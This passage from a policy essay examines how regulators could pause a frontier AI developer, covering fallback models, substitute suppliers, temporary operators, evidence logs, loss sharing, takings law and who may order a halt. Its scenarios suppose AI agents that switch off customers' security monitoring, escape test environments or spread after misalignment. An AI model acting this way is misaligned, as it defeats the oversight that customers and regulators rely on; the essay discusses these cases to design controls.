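An earlier model from the same developer is usually the easiest replacement, because customers' software and contracts already work with it. If training stops too, the idle training computers can help run the earlier model. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the June order, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig still told companies to consider their business continuity needs.

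Automatic switching between models is already routine. Fable passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. When it returned in July, its new safety classifiers sometimes blocked ordinary programming work. Vercel, which routes requests to different developers' models, told customers to set up fallbacks so that another model would answer blocked requests (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). For an essential service, someone would also have to check beforehand that the fallback was good enough for the task and safe to keep using.

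The previous model will probably do the work best, but is also the most likely to share the halted model's fault, because developers reuse data and training methods. A model from two generations back is less likely to share it but may not be able to do the job, and attackers have had longer to find its weaknesses. Keeping both ready would be worthwhile for the most important services.

Developers often retire old models to free up computers, so the plan should forbid them to retire a designated fallback until they have tested a replacement. It should also specify how long switching to the fallback would take. Microsoft's internal AI standard from 2022, which Perez discusses, requires teams to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every place where the system runs.

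### Arrange substitute suppliers

If none of the developer's earlier models is suitable, customers will need another supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to write and test exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The firms' contracts with these suppliers must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing its services.

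That period would be useless if a pause order stopped the supplier immediately. British bank regulators also ask firms to plan for a "stressed exit", in which a supplier fails suddenly, and this is the better model for a pause. The UK can designate technology companies whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties" and supervise them directly. Shelby reports that commentators expect these to include major AI and cloud companies.

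Exit plans that each look sensible may be impossible to carry out together. Suppose the paused developer handles 40% of all requests and its competitors handle 60%. If the competitors have enough spare computing power for a tenth more work, they can take on 6 of those 40 percentage points, or 15% of the displaced work. Someone has to decide in advance which customers get the spare capacity.

Each customer could reserve capacity for itself, which rewards those who prepare but favours those with the most money. Alternatively, the regulator could assign customers to suppliers, as Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, does when a small energy company fails. Ofgem appoints a "supplier of last resort" to take over the company's customers, so their gas and electricity stay on. It did this for more than two dozen companies in 2021 and early 2022. A regulator could do the same for essential AI services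 and leave everyone else to find their own substitute. But customers who expect the regulator to find them a supplier have less reason to arrange one.

The method also has a size limit. Bulb, an energy company with about 1.5 million customers, was too large for Ofgem to hand over this way. An administrator ran it for about 13 months until another supplier, Octopus, took over. The largest AI developers would probably also be too large to hand over.

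### Separate research from customer service

A regulator can stop research without disturbing customers only if research and customer products don't depend on the same systems. OpenAI must already separate them to some extent, since it halted work in its research clusters in July 2026 while its products stayed online. The simplest improvement is to give each its own computers, passwords and access rights.

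A developer could also serve its customers through a subsidiary with its own engineers, cloud contracts and licence to run released models. Large British banks have had to do something similar since 2019, keeping household deposits and payments in a "ring-fenced" company so that losses in investment banking are less likely to reach them. The subsidiary could keep serving customers while research stopped, and officials could put it under outside control without taking over the research.

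This would be expensive. Some engineers would have to do the same work twice, and another copy of the weights could be stolen. Legally separating the subsidiary would also achieve little if it needed the parent's researchers every time something broke.

Separate systems should therefore come first. A subsidiary makes the most sense for developers with many essential customers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests obligations that increase with an AI company's importance to society, as capital requirements do for the world's largest banks.

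### Name a temporary operator

During a pause of a few days or weeks, the developer's managers should usually stay in charge of whatever is still running, with an independent monitor to check that they obey the pause order. The managers know the systems and want to keep their customers. But they might refuse the order or hide evidence, so the plan should name a temporary operator, an outsider with legal authority to run the service.

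In Britain, a company that provides an essential service can be put into special administration, in which a court appoints an administrator whose main job is to keep the service going. Railtrack, which owned the national rail network, went into a procedure of this kind in 2001, and trains continued to run during the year it took to transfer the network to Network Rail. A court can appoint an administrator for a water company that seriously breaches its main duties, even if the company is solvent. That makes the water procedure a closer model for AI than orderly liquidation authority in the US, which applies only to companies in default or danger of default.

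Finding an operator for an AI developer would be harder than finding one for an energy supplier, which mostly buys energy and sends bills. A competitor would have the right skills, but it would also learn the developer's secrets. The cloud company that hosts the model has the machines, but it may also own shares in the developer. A government agency could misuse its access. Mehta warns that an official AI coordinator could demand backdoors or punish companies out of political favour.

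A small group of independent engineers, vetted in advance, is probably the least bad choice. They would direct the developer's own staff, because no outside team could learn the systems over a weekend. The group would need three things from the first hour:

- Access to the weights. These should stay on their existing servers. The operator should be allowed to run approved models and fix security problems, but not to copy the weights, retrain the models or make them more capable. An independent company could hold the necessary passwords and software in escrow, as some business customers already arrange in case a software supplier fails.
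- Staff. The plan should name at least two people who can do each essential job and offer them retention pay.
- Computing power. Cloud contracts must allow the operator to use the machines the developer has rented.

### Preserve the evidence

Investigators need records to find out what went wrong, and some ways of halting could destroy those records. Perez notes that cutting the power can corrupt logs. Copying everything first would prevent this, but the delay would be hard to justify if agents were attacking somebody at the time. Developers can avoid this choice by continuously sending logs to separate storage that neither the agents nor the staff running them can alter.

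The Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of how a system behaves). The company would also have to tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

A pause plan should also cover the evidence investigators may need. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators learned a lot from the agents' messages to one another. They might also need saved copies of the model from earlier in training, the versions of other software in use, and a record of who approved what. Many of these records will contain customers' confidential data, so the plan should specify who may read them and for how long.

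### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

When a bank fails, its payment system usually still works and can be transferred to a bridge company. An AI developer's service may itself be the danger, in which case there is no safe operation to transfer, and the plan has to keep hospitals that rely on the model working without it.

Bank staff mostly stay in their jobs through a resolution, but an AI developer's engineers may have offers from competitors within a day. Retention pay may not persuade people who joined to do research to spend months keeping old models running. The people who maintain essential services should therefore not be those whose research the order stops.

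Copies of a model may also remain after the developer has switched it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that product recalls are a poor guide to AI because nobody can recall released weights. The developer can keep a register of authorised copies and have partners disable theirs, but it can't do this with stolen copies or with open-weight models, which anybody can download. The Kill Switch Act as currently written doesn't cover open-weight models, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor. When dangerous copies are already in circulation, a pause can stop the developer from making the problem worse, but the plan must also help potential victims defend themselves.

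In a banking crisis, central banks can lend enormous sums if other safeguards fail. Mehta points out that there is no equivalent for a misaligned system that has spread.

### A fault in one new model

Suppose a developer's newest model has been on sale for three weeks when inspectors discover that its agents sometimes switch off customers' security monitoring. A payments company uses the model to detect fraud, a hospital group uses it to draft discharge notes, and thousands of businesses use it to write software.

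The developer immediately cuts the model's access to tools and holds any large transfers or deletions that agents have requested. Inspectors then run the developer's previous model through the test that exposed the fault, and it passes. The payments company can tolerate only two hours without its fraud checks, so it switches to the previous model first. Doctors write notes by hand until the hospital group can switch that evening. Software customers follow over the next day, as the developer adds computers to run the older model.

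The developer also stops training the new model's successor, because the successor uses the same method. The developer's managers stay in charge while a monitor oversees them. The regulator sends the test to the other developers but has no reason to pause any of them unless their models fail it.

This plan could still fail if the previous model was updated using the new model's answers, because it might have picked up the same fault. One successful test would not rule out a hidden version of that fault, so the plan needs a record of what each model was trained on. Some agents might also regain access to the new model through a company that resells it, so the order has to cover resellers too.

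### A fault common to every developer

Now suppose the previous model fails the same test, and so do the best models from two competitors. Developers may share training data, software tools or testing methods, and staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. Mehta lists these among the links a central body should monitor and would treat it as a warning if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two or more developers within a reporting period.

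Having several suppliers helps much less in this situation. Suppose each of n developers independently has a serious fault with probability p, and there is also a probability c that one fault affects them all. The chance that no supplier is safe is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

If p is 10% and there are three developers, independent faults alone would leave a customer with no safe supplier 0.1% of the time. If c is 2%, that rises to about 2.1%, and adding a fourth developer lowers it only to about 2.01%. The risk never falls below c, however many suppliers the customer has. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds a similar floor for large groups of agents built on the same model. Dividing the agents into separate groups can limit how far a problem spreads, but only preventing the shared fault or removing the common dependence lowers the floor.

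The regulator could order every developer to disable only the dangerous capability. For example, if agents can switch off security monitoring only when they have access to tools, all developers could remove that access while their models continue to answer questions. If the regulator halted only one developer, customers would move to other models with the same fault. Halting all AI services because of one test would be a very damaging mistake if the test turned out to be wrong.

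Sometimes even this won't be enough, because the answers themselves are dangerous. Essential services would then have to fall back on much older models that pass the test, on conventional software, or on people. Employers would have to keep paying some staff who could still do the work by hand, which will seem wasteful in a normal year. Perez adds that the regulator needs its own such plan, so that it isn't relying on the systems it may have to stop.

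An industry-wide halt also needs more than voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant, whom Perez quotes, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". AI developers would be even harder to hold together, because those that paused could lose customers to any that kept going. The order should therefore bind all of them at once, and the regulator could let each service resume as its model passed inspection, much as American banks reopened one by one in 1933.

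The regulator should test the other developers' models for the fault before it sends customers to them, and use the results to decide whether to halt only the first developer or all of them. If testing would take too long, it could pause the first developer and, until the results arrive, stop the others from taking on new work and have essential services use manual methods.

### How to tell a usable plan from a paper one

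A developer can write a reassuring plan without preparing for anything, so a reviewer should look for preparations that cost money and for claims that a test could disprove.

| Part of the plan | Paper version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | A list of large customers | Functions with a maximum outage and minimum accuracy that customers have agreed |
| Narrow halt | A promise to act proportionately | Controls that an outsider has seen working |
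| Earlier model | The name of a model | A model with reserved computers, tested on customers' real tasks |
| Substitute supplier | A competitor's offer to help | A contract for a fixed amount of capacity |
| Separation | An organisation chart | A service that has run for a week without research staff or systems |
| Temporary operator | "A suitably qualified person" | Named people whose passwords work |
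| Evidence | A policy on keeping records | Logs from which investigators have reconstructed a past incident |

Some checks need only simple arithmetic. If a fallback takes three days to start and the hospital can tolerate only four hours without the service, the plan fails. It also fails if several customers have reserved the same spare computers and there aren't enough for all of them. The reviewer can spot that shortage only by reading the plans together, which is a good argument for Mengesha's registry.

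The reviewer should also reject a plan with only one option. Swiss officials had prepared only one way to resolve Credit Suisse, and it didn't include the sale they came to prefer. A pause plan that relies only on switching to an earlier model has the same weakness, because that model may share the fault.

Some developers may write a plan that makes a pause look impossible. The reviewer should treat this as a fault to correct, as American regulators did when they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion until it produced an acceptable living will. A developer that says it can't move a hospital to another model within a month should have to explain what changes would make the move possible and when it will complete them.

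## Settle who bears the losses

A pause plan can keep a hospital running, but somebody still has to pay for the developer's idle computers, its lost sales and the hospital's switch to another model. If the law doesn't settle who pays, everyone who might have to pay has a reason to lobby against a pause order. Zhang describes how, in a bank panic, people facing losses press politicians and regulators for a bailout just when officials are least sure what is happening.

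Uncertainty about who will bear the losses makes the lobbying worse. Suppose a pause will cost $10 billion, and the developer's shareholders, lenders, cloud suppliers and customers each think there is a 50% chance that they will bear all of it. Together they expect to lose $20 billion, so they will fight the pause as though it cost twice as much.

Deciding beforehand who bears the losses won't stop those people from objecting or guarantee that they will pay. When Credit Suisse collapsed, Swiss officials wiped out its riskiest bonds, known as Additional Tier 1, but spared the holders of other bonds, which the rules allowed officials to convert into shares. Still, investors who know they will bear losses first can demand a higher return for the risk, and politicians will find it easier to refuse them than to refuse a hospital.

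### How long the cash would last

An invented developer earns $5 billion a month, owes $5 billion a month in fixed payments and holds $30 billion in cash. The payments continue during a pause. If the developer keeps a share r of its revenue and must immediately repay debts of D billion dollars, its cash lasts

(30 − D) / (5 − 5r) months.

If all service stops, the cash lasts 6 months. If the developer can keep selling an older model that retains 70% of its revenue, it uses up only $1.5 billion a month, and the cash lasts 20 months. Something like this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models and kept selling all its others. If only training stops, current revenue still covers the payments.

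Now suppose the developer's loan contracts let lenders demand $20 billion as soon as any authority orders a halt. The developer's remaining cash would last 2 months if all service stopped, and under 7 months if it kept serving the older model. Even a halt to training alone, which loses no revenue, would cost the developer two-thirds of its cash. A stay that barred lenders from using this clause would restore the original figures.

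| | All service stops | Older model keeps 70% of revenue | Only training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early repayment | 6 months | 20 months | Revenue covers payments |
| Lenders demand $20 billion | 2 months | Under 7 months | Revenue covers payments, but only $10 billion is left |
| Same clause, with a stay | 6 months | 20 months | Revenue covers payments |
| Stay, and some debt converts to shares when cash falls to $15 billion | 6¾ months | 40 months | No conversion |

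### A stay that lasts as long as the pause

The one-day stay for failed US banks gives the FDIC time to move their contracts, but a paused developer keeps its contracts and may need protection for months. The stay should cover lenders, landlords and cloud companies, as well as any contract that would end because a related company's contract had ended. These firms could still act if the developer missed a payment, since otherwise the law would be making them provide services without being paid.

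Customers should not have to bear the losses. A hospital that needs another supplier must be free to leave, and it shouldn't have to make minimum payments for a service it isn't getting. Letting customers leave and stop paying will use up the developer's cash sooner, so any estimate of how long the money will last should assume that some do.

Lenders can fairly complain that their security shrinks while a stay makes them wait. In the example, three months without any service would reduce the developer's cash from $30 billion to $15 billion. Lenders would therefore charge developers more for loans from the start, even if nobody ever ordered a pause. Limiting the stay to, say, 90 days, which only a court could extend, would keep that added cost down. But without any stay, each lender has a reason to demand its money before the others do, and together they could bankrupt a company that would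 have repaid them all.

The US Congress once considered something similar. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the country's nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 1945. In 1943 the Senate passed a bill to protect the mine owners from their creditors, according to a note in the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The House never voted on the bill.

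### Shareholders first, then debt that converts

Shareholders should take the first losses, since they would have kept the profits. A developer should not pay dividends or buy back shares during a pause. The law could also require it to hold enough cash to cover six months of fixed payments. That cash belongs to the shareholders, so they would be paying for the pause without anyone having to collect money from them. The rule would also discourage the developer from becoming too costly to stop, because each additional $1 billion in monthly fixed payments would require another $6 billion in cash. The drawback is that the rule ties up money a developer would much rather spend on chips.

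None of this requires the government to take anyone's shares, though a pause may make them worth less. Bernie Sanders did propose taking half the stock of major AI firms, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, called "a pretty obvious case of confiscation" that would require compensation.

Some lenders could take losses next, by holding bonds that turn into shares if the developer runs short of cash. Suppose $1 billion of the monthly payments goes to such bonds, and they convert when cash falls to $15 billion. After a complete halt, they would convert in the fourth month, and the developer would last only about three weeks longer. With the older model still on sale, it would last 40 months instead of 20. Conversion stops some payments but brings in no new money, so it helps most when the developer is still earning.

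A trigger based on cash is better than one based on the pause order, because if the order converted the bonds, their owners would fight even a one-week pause. Zhang and the law professor Albert Choi argued in earlier work that such bonds do not keep big banks going in turbulent times as regulators intended. Banks and the developer's own suppliers shouldn't hold many of these bonds, because a pause could then hurt those firms twice.

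### Emergency loans

A complete nine-month halt would leave the hypothetical developer $15 billion short. A public or industry fund could lend it that amount on terms like those of the Orderly Liquidation Fund, with interest above the market rate and repayment before other creditors. The loan should fund only what cannot safely stop, such as essential services, the security of the model's weights, and the staff who maintain both.

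Repaying the loan would be hard because this developer's revenue only just covers its fixed payments in a normal month. If revenue rose to $6 billion after the pause, the developer could repay the loan in 15 months, ignoring interest. If revenue didn't rise, the fund would have to accept new shares instead and sell them. The model's weights would be poor collateral, because a government that seized them would own a model it had just judged too dangerous to run.

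A government that has lent $15 billion also has a reason to end the pause early. An industry fund would reduce this conflict of interest. Charging competitors for any shortfall seems fairer than charging careful banks for a reckless one, since the competitors will have gained the paused developer's customers. But if every developer has the same fault and stops, no competitor will have gained customers, and only the government will have enough money to lend.

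The terms of any loan should be public before a pause begins, whoever the lender is. The word "backstop" alone caused an uproar in November 2025, and a loan that officials negotiated during a pause would look like a bailout even if the developer repaid it in full.

### Insurance for customers

A hospital group could buy insurance against a 19-day pause that would cost it $17 million without a backup and $1 million with one. If the chance of such a pause is 5% a year, the group's expected loss is $850,000 a year without the backup and $50,000 with it. If the insurer based its premium on expected loss, having a backup could save the group up to $800,000 a year, which would give it a reason to prepare. A fixed payment for each day of the pause would avoid arguments about the exact loss when the group needed the money.

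However, a pause would affect every policyholder on the same day, whereas a house fire usually leads to one claim. Insurers would therefore probably limit their total payout or ask the government to cover the rest. They would also lobby against the order if they stood to lose billions. The developer shouldn't be able to insure all its lost profit, because it would then have less reason to be careful enough to avoid a pause.

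### Does the US Constitution require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The duty is clearest when the government seizes property. Since 1922 the courts have also recognised that a regulation can go far enough to count as a taking, but owners usually find it much harder to win compensation for a regulation than for a seizure.

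The gold mine owners sued for compensation. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won, but in 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing, because it had only made them stop mining and had never occupied or used the mines. But when the government seized a coal mine in 1943 and ran it to avert a strike, the Court treated the seizure as a taking, even though it was temporary, and the owner recovered the losses caused by how the government ran the mine.

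Together, these cases mean that officials who switch off a developer's entire service might owe it nothing, while officials who appoint a temporary operator to keep hospitals running might have to pay for using the developer's property. Nuclear law makes the same distinction. If the regulator revokes a plant's licence and then takes over the plant because the public still needs it, *42 USC 2238* requires compensation for its use. An AI law should set aside money for the operator, so that officials don't choose the more harmful full shutdown because it costs the government less.

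The length of a pause also matters. Planners around Lake Tahoe stopped landowners from building for 32 months while writing rules to protect the water. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court refused to treat every temporary ban on using land as a taking, partly because land recovers its value when the ban ends. It also feared that officials who had to pay would rush decisions or give up on moratoria, and that landowners would hurry to build before the rules were ready. A developer that expected a pause could similarly hurry to finish training.

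The Court added that bans of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, because court orders had followed the moratorium. In an earlier case, he noted, a supposedly permanent ban had lasted less than two years.

To decide whether a government restriction requires compensation, courts usually weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A three-month stop to training would probably not require compensation if existing products stayed on sale, but a two-year halt to everything the developer sells might.

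The owners' expectations depend partly on the law at the time they invested. In the 1970s Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant in South Carolina to separate plutonium from used nuclear fuel. The government stopped considering operating licences in 1977 because the plutonium could be used in weapons, and the company's owners sought $500 million, according to the US Claims Court's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. They lost because the appeals court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the owners had built the plant knowing they might never get a licence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America* (1988). AI developers don't need an operating licence, so they could argue that they had no such warning. Passing a pause law before they invest more would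 weaken that argument.

The government can also cite an emergency as a defence. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, collects cases in which courts flatly refused compensation for emergency or national security measures, including business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also shows that these exceptions are less reliable than they look, because a judge still has to decide whether one applies. The current Supreme Court has tended to favour property owners.

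Acting without clear authority could be especially expensive. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic because the health agency that ordered it had exceeded its powers. Landlords then sued for compensation, and an appeals court allowed their claim to proceed. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium* reports that the government failed to get that decision reconsidered, and Reason puts the landlords' demand at $23 billion. A government that paused a developer unlawfully could see the pause overturned and still have to pay compensation. The order against Fable, whose legal basis nobody has published, carried some of this risk.

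The model weights need separate protection. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that developers protect them as trade secrets, and that publishing a trade secret destroys it. Giving an operator or inspector confidential access is therefore safer than forcing public disclosure. Musser also advises lawmakers to provide a way to claim compensation. An appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that had none, while the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes to arbitration first. A pause law could also send compensation disputes to arbitration, so that the order takes effect while they are being decided.

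Restructuring raises a different problem because the owners may not get their company back. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, recounts TikTok's argument that the law requiring its sale was a taking. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in December 2024, partly because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could sell the business instead of losing it. An authority that orders a sale should let the owners keep what the buyer pays.

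### What Germany paid its nuclear operators

Germany spent ten years arguing about compensation for halting nuclear power. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each nuclear plant could produce. In late 2010 parliament raised the limits by an average of 12 years' production. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament had cancelled the increase and set fixed closing dates, and eight reactors closed at once.

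The operators sued, and in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the closures mostly lawful. The government had not expropriated the plants, because it had acquired nothing. It also owed nothing for the 12 cancelled years as such. But the law had to make up for two narrower losses. Two companies could no longer use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002 as part of an earlier settlement. Some operators had also invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011, just after parliament had encouraged them to expect the plants to run longer.

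Parliament tried to fix this in 2018, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled that parliament still had not done what the first judgment required. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The payments covered unused allowances, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and wasted investments. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, also dropped a claim before the World Bank's arbitration tribunal. Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021) gives a slightly higher total.

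The closures went ahead while the dispute about money continued, so such a dispute need not delay a halt. The court's distinction would also work for AI, where a developer that built a data centre at the government's request would have a stronger claim than one that merely expected to sell more. But a developer under a sudden and complete halt could not limit its losses as the German operators could, by keeping some plants running for years and using up many of their allowances.

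### Should the law pay more than it has to?

The case for compensation is strongest for the owners of a solvent developer. Unlike a failed bank's shareholders, they would lose money because of the order itself. The developer may have broken no law, and the test that prompted the order may turn out to be wrong. Its owners would then have paid for everybody else's safety. The Supreme Court has said the Fifth Amendment should stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public ought to share. Compensation would also make it more expensive for a government to pause a company it merely dislikes.

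The reply is that solvency shows only that customers pay enough to cover the developer's costs, which leave out the risk to everyone else. If a model could cause enormous damage that the developer would never pay for, some of the developer's profit exists because other people carry that risk. The owners also get the company back afterwards, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about orders like the one in June. This reply is persuasive when the danger comes from the developer's own model, but weaker when a regulator stops five developers because of a fault in one, or acts on bad evidence.

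Compensation also changes how a developer behaves, both for better and for worse. In the earlier worked example, the developer faced a 30% chance of losing 50 in a pause, an expected loss of 15. With a pause plan in force, it was therefore worth spending 10 to become too entangled to stop. If the government refunded half the loss, the developer would expect to lose 7.5 and would no longer spend the 10. But it would also no longer spend 10 on a safety measure that removed the need for a pause.

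The refund could also deter the official who has to pay it from ordering a pause. With the plan in force, a pause costs society 60 at the developer's normal level of entanglement and prevents harm of 100. The refund of 25 only moves money from taxpayers to the developer, but an official with a budget may count it as another cost. The developer could then bring the total to 105, enough to stop the pause, by adding two units of entanglement at a cost to itself of only 4. A fund that collected the money from developers beforehand would help, because the official would not have to find the 25 during the crisis.

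Paying the developer more when its customers suffer more harm would be worse still, because it would reward the developer for having more customers without backups. It makes more sense to pay the harmed customers directly, up to a fixed limit, and to pay less to any that ignored a requirement to prepare.

The developer should normally get nothing for lost profits. It should get its direct costs back if a later review finds that officials had no reasonable basis for the pause, given the evidence they had at the time. That exception would make officials somewhat more hesitant to order a pause. They would hesitate far more if the developer were compensated whenever the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared, because a regulator that acts early enough to prevent a disaster will often be unable to prove that one was coming.

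## Decide who may order a pause, on what evidence and with what review

Even when the law has settled who pays for a pause, an official has to decide whether to order one, usually before the evidence is complete. The official could leave a dangerous model running or halt a harmless one, and many rules that reduce the risk of one mistake increase the risk of the other.

### Existing and proposed powers

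Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven have a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Perez counts any rule that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that it can be halted.

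The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. Seven of the remaining 27 have one, but some of the seven are weak. California's act only requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for ordering one. Vietnam assigns responsibility most clearly, and its agencies can require a developer to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

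The United States has no law that gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. In September 2026 the President and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends audits but doesn't mention halting anything. The administration also runs what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for new models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. British peers called for a kill switch in September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), and the government had rejected the idea by the middle of that month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

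Five texts show how far apart the options are:

| Law or proposal | Who could halt a model | Grounds | Review | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, afterwards | The model stays on sale |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | The state, with no official named | An "emergency" | Not specified | The model keeps running |
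| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | The Secretary, then an appeals court | The model keeps running |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | The government, if it persuades a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, beforehand | The model stays available |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | The developer may release |

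Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require the milder step of reducing a model's risks only after its evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. The power also covers only models on the market, so it would not have applied to the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

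*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations, not a law. They would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This is one of the few proposals that would apply to a company's internal work before it has anything to release.

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic earned about nine times that each day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford to pay and carry on. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

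Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. It proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release, conducted by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The proposal gives no one the authority to order a pause, though it may be a sensible start for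 an agency that still needs staff and computers.

### One decision-maker or several

The Kill Switch Act would let one Secretary decide after consulting two other officials. A proposed California ballot initiative would instead create a commission of seven appointed experts (Attorney General of California, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*, 2026). According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities.

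To compare the two approaches, suppose each official, judging independently, would approve 90% of justified pauses and 20% of unjustified ones.

| Rule | Justified pauses approved | Unjustified pauses approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 1% |

Requiring all three officials to agree, as Title II does with its three approvals, almost eliminates unjustified pauses but also blocks more than a quarter of the justified ones. A majority vote allows fewer unjustified pauses than a single official would, and also blocks fewer justified ones.

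This advantage disappears if the officials are timid. If fear of the disruption made each of them approve only 40% of justified pauses, a majority of three would approve just 35%, so a committee would do slightly worse than a single official. Most of the advantage is also lost if the members don't judge independently, for example because the same president can dismiss all of them.

It makes sense to let one named official order a short, narrow halt and to require a majority of an independent board to extend or widen it. Board members should have fixed terms and no financial interest in a developer or its competitors. A company could divide the decision similarly by letting on-call staff order the first stop, as OpenAI now does.

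When several bodies hold the same power and each can use it without a vote, each can assume that another will act. Korea's agency heads are in this position. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that authority can be so diffuse that it "becomes useless precisely when it matters most".

### A fixed trigger or a judgement

A trigger is an event or finding that permits or requires a pause. Ansgar Walther and Lucy White, in *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution* (2020), explain why officials with discretion may be too lenient. A regulator often knows more about a weak bank than the bank's creditors do. If it imposes heavy losses on bondholders, other creditors conclude that the bank is in worse shape than they thought and withdraw their money. To avoid this, the regulator imposes smaller losses than it should. A rule can solve this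 problem by requiring heavy losses whenever public information about the bank is bad enough. Creditors already have that information, so the losses give them no new reason to withdraw their money.

An AI regulator that acted on secret evidence would have a similar worry, because customers and investors would wonder what else it knew. If the law made an agent's escape from its test environment grounds for a pause, and the escape was already public, the order would alarm them less. But Walther and White's solution needs good public information. Banks publish accounts and have share prices that move every minute, whereas AI developers design and interpret many of the tests of their own models.

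US bank regulators have worked with fixed triggers since 1992. During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual cost much larger. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a rule that requires increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. A bank that drops below the minimum must submit a plan to raise capital and limit its growth. Once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must close it within 90 days unless they document why another course would be better.

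The record is disappointing. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the financial crisis in 2011 and found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it. Capital was the wrong thing to watch, because it usually falls only after loans have gone bad or managers have made serious mistakes. Regulators were free to act sooner but did so inconsistently. SVB still counted as "well capitalized" when it collapsed, because its capital ratio ignored most of the losses on its bonds.

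The review looked mainly at banks that failed, so it could easily have missed those that raised capital early because they feared the trigger. Regulators told the auditors that some banks did this. So the rule may have worked better at pushing banks to act early than at rescuing them once they were in trouble. Still, a trigger that reacts too late gives officials an excuse to wait.

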